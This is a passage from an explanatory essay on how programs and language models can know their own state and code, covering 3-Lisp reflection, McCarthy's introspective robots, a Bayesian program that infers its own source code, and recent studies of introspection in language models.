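Smith also imagines someone who capsizes a canoe in difficult rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs to know what she was doing at the moment of the accident, and neither her name nor a general description of herself would help. Her conclusions must also be able to change how she paddles, so the causal connection has to run in both directions.

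Smith designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, that provides this connection. At any point in a calculation, a 3-Lisp program can obtain descriptions of what each name currently stands for and what the program still has to do. A thermostat written in 3-Lisp could pause before its last line and find that `t` stands for 17, and that it still has to compare this with 18 and send the result to the heater. It could also change either description and continue the calculation from the changed version.

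John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted robots to be able to observe their own memories. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) treats a program's consciousness of itself as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. In a later version of the paper, he calls what a robot learns by observing its own information *introspective knowledge*. A robot often needs this knowledge to recognise that its memory doesn't settle a question and that it must look elsewhere. For example, a thermostat that has to decide whether a window is open could search its memory, find nothing about the window, and check a sensor. From the search, it would learn something about its present state that is not in its source code.

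A program can therefore know what it is doing now, but not just by having its code. The quine reproduces its whole text but cannot inspect its own state, and a 3-Lisp program can inspect its state without storing its whole text. The 3-Lisp thermostat's knowledge of `t` is also a posteriori, because it depends on the reading.

Whether this thermostat is *aware* of the reading depends partly on which account of introspection is right. If introspection is a detector, as Armstrong thought, the thermostat has one too, though it detects a number rather than a pain. Burge's self-verifying judgements each contain the thought they are about, so they do not fit Armstrong's account. The thermostat's description of its reading is separate from the reading, so a fault could make them disagree. If people are aware of their thoughts in Burge's way, the thermostat lacks that kind of awareness and has only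 a fast, detailed report on itself.

### A program that discovers its own source code

In *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes* (2025), Chandra, Liu and colleagues describe a program that starts without its source code and works it out. They call it a *gauguine*, after the quine and Paul Gauguin, who painted *Where do we come from? What are we? Where are we going?* They repeatedly ask the program to guess its own source code, giving it only its previous guesses and never telling it whether any of them was right.

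The gauguine works as follows:

1. It starts with a large range of candidate programs and gives each a starting probability, which is usually higher for simpler ones.
2. For each candidate, it calculates how likely that candidate would have been to make the first guess with an empty list, the second guess after seeing the first, the third after seeing the first two, and so on.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to combine these results with the starting probabilities.
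4. It picks a guess at random in proportion to the new probabilities, so a candidate with a probability of 0.6 becomes the guess 60% of the time.
5. A separate procedure adds the guess to the list and runs the gauguine again.

If g is a candidate and h₁ to hₙ are the past guesses, the second and third steps amount to

P(g | h₁, …, hₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(h₁ | g) × P(h₂ | g, h₁) × … × P(hₙ | g, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁)

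where ∝ means "is proportional to". The gauguine's own text is one of the candidates, but it is complicated, so its starting probability is tiny. It can win only if it explains the list much better than its simpler rivals do.

Chandra and colleagues use playing cards to show how a complicated rule can be more probable than a simpler one. Someone secretly chooses a rule, puts all the cards that fit it in a pile, and draws four times, returning the card each time. The draws are the king, queen, king and jack of clubs. "Face cards" is a simpler rule than "face cards of clubs", but it fits 12 cards, while the more specific rule fits three. Each draw therefore has a probability of 1/12 under the simpler rule and 1/3 under the specific one. Over four draws, the evidence favours the specific rule by 256 to 1. Their program gives it a final probability of 0.37, against 0.14 for the simpler rule.

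The gauguine usually considers several wrong theories about itself before it finds the right one:

| Theory | What the gauguine would do if it were true | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wild guesser | Ignore the list and pick every guess using the starting probabilities | It is typically the first guess, because it is so simple |
| Omniscient | Make the same correct guess every time | It usually fails by the second guess, because the guesses differ |
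| Memoryless | Learn from the list, but treat each past guess as if it came from a program with an empty list | It is more probable than the truth for about the first seven guesses |

Chandra and colleagues ran the gauguine 100 times. Other theories began to compete with the wild guesser after about five guesses, and the gauguine reliably guessed its own source code after about ten. It almost always succeeded within 15 guesses.

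The wrong guesses help because they are evidence about the program that made them. Chandra compares this to rereading his teenage journals at 25. The theories he had about himself at 15 were worthless, but they showed him how he had thought.

The gauguine's knowledge of its code is a posteriori, because its justification for the right answer comes from a list it receives as input. When the list is empty, it typically guesses wrongly. Chandra and colleagues therefore call the gauguine an "empiricist" and the quine a "nativist". They argue that a program can learn about itself from its own output without circularity, because the interpreter is outside the program and each run produces a new event for the program to observe.

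The gauguine still needs some coded knowledge, because it uses a grammar from its programmers to generate the candidates. If it had to learn this grammar, it would need another grammar to generate the options, so some coded knowledge has to be there at the start. Also, if two candidates had different texts but always made the same guesses, they would fit every list equally well, and only their starting probabilities could separate them.

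The gauguine learns its text from experience, but it also takes a form of the identity premise for granted, because it assumes that the guesses on the list are its own. If someone replaced them with a long list from the wild guesser, the gauguine should become confident that it was the wild guesser, which is the same mistake the robot at the window makes.

Some philosophers think that people know themselves in a similar way. According to *How we know our own minds*, people learn their own attitudes by quickly and unconsciously interpreting themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others. The gauguine interprets its past guesses as an observer would. An outsider with the same list and the same starting probabilities could reach the same conclusion with the same amount of computation, so the gauguine does not introspect by Song and colleagues' definition. *How we know our own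 minds* accepts that people can introspect their perceptions and mental images, so a person may have evidence that outsiders lack. For example, Katherine, who wondered whether she wanted a second child, had words running through her mind that nobody else could hear.

Trained language models do not normally receive their own code either, and researchers disagree about when a model's report about itself counts as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) requires only a causal connection between the internal state and the report. Song and colleagues also require an advantage over outsiders, and they found none when four models judged their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random their text is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires that a report be accurate, depend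 on the state it describes, not rely on the model's earlier outputs, and come from an internal representation of that state. Lindsey inserted patterns representing concepts into the internal activity of several Claude models, and the best two detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under favourable settings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that other models often confused such insertions with manipulative prompts, so the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could identify which of ten positions contained an insertion. Their average accuracies ranged from 44% to 66%, against 10% for guessing, and a few components helped to determine whether they reported a change and where. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*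 (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.6% accuracy in a similar test with nine sentences. But a simple classifier could find the altered sentence more often than chance even in an untrained network, so a correct answer need not show that a model has wider access to its own workings. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that models can have privileged access on some tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.
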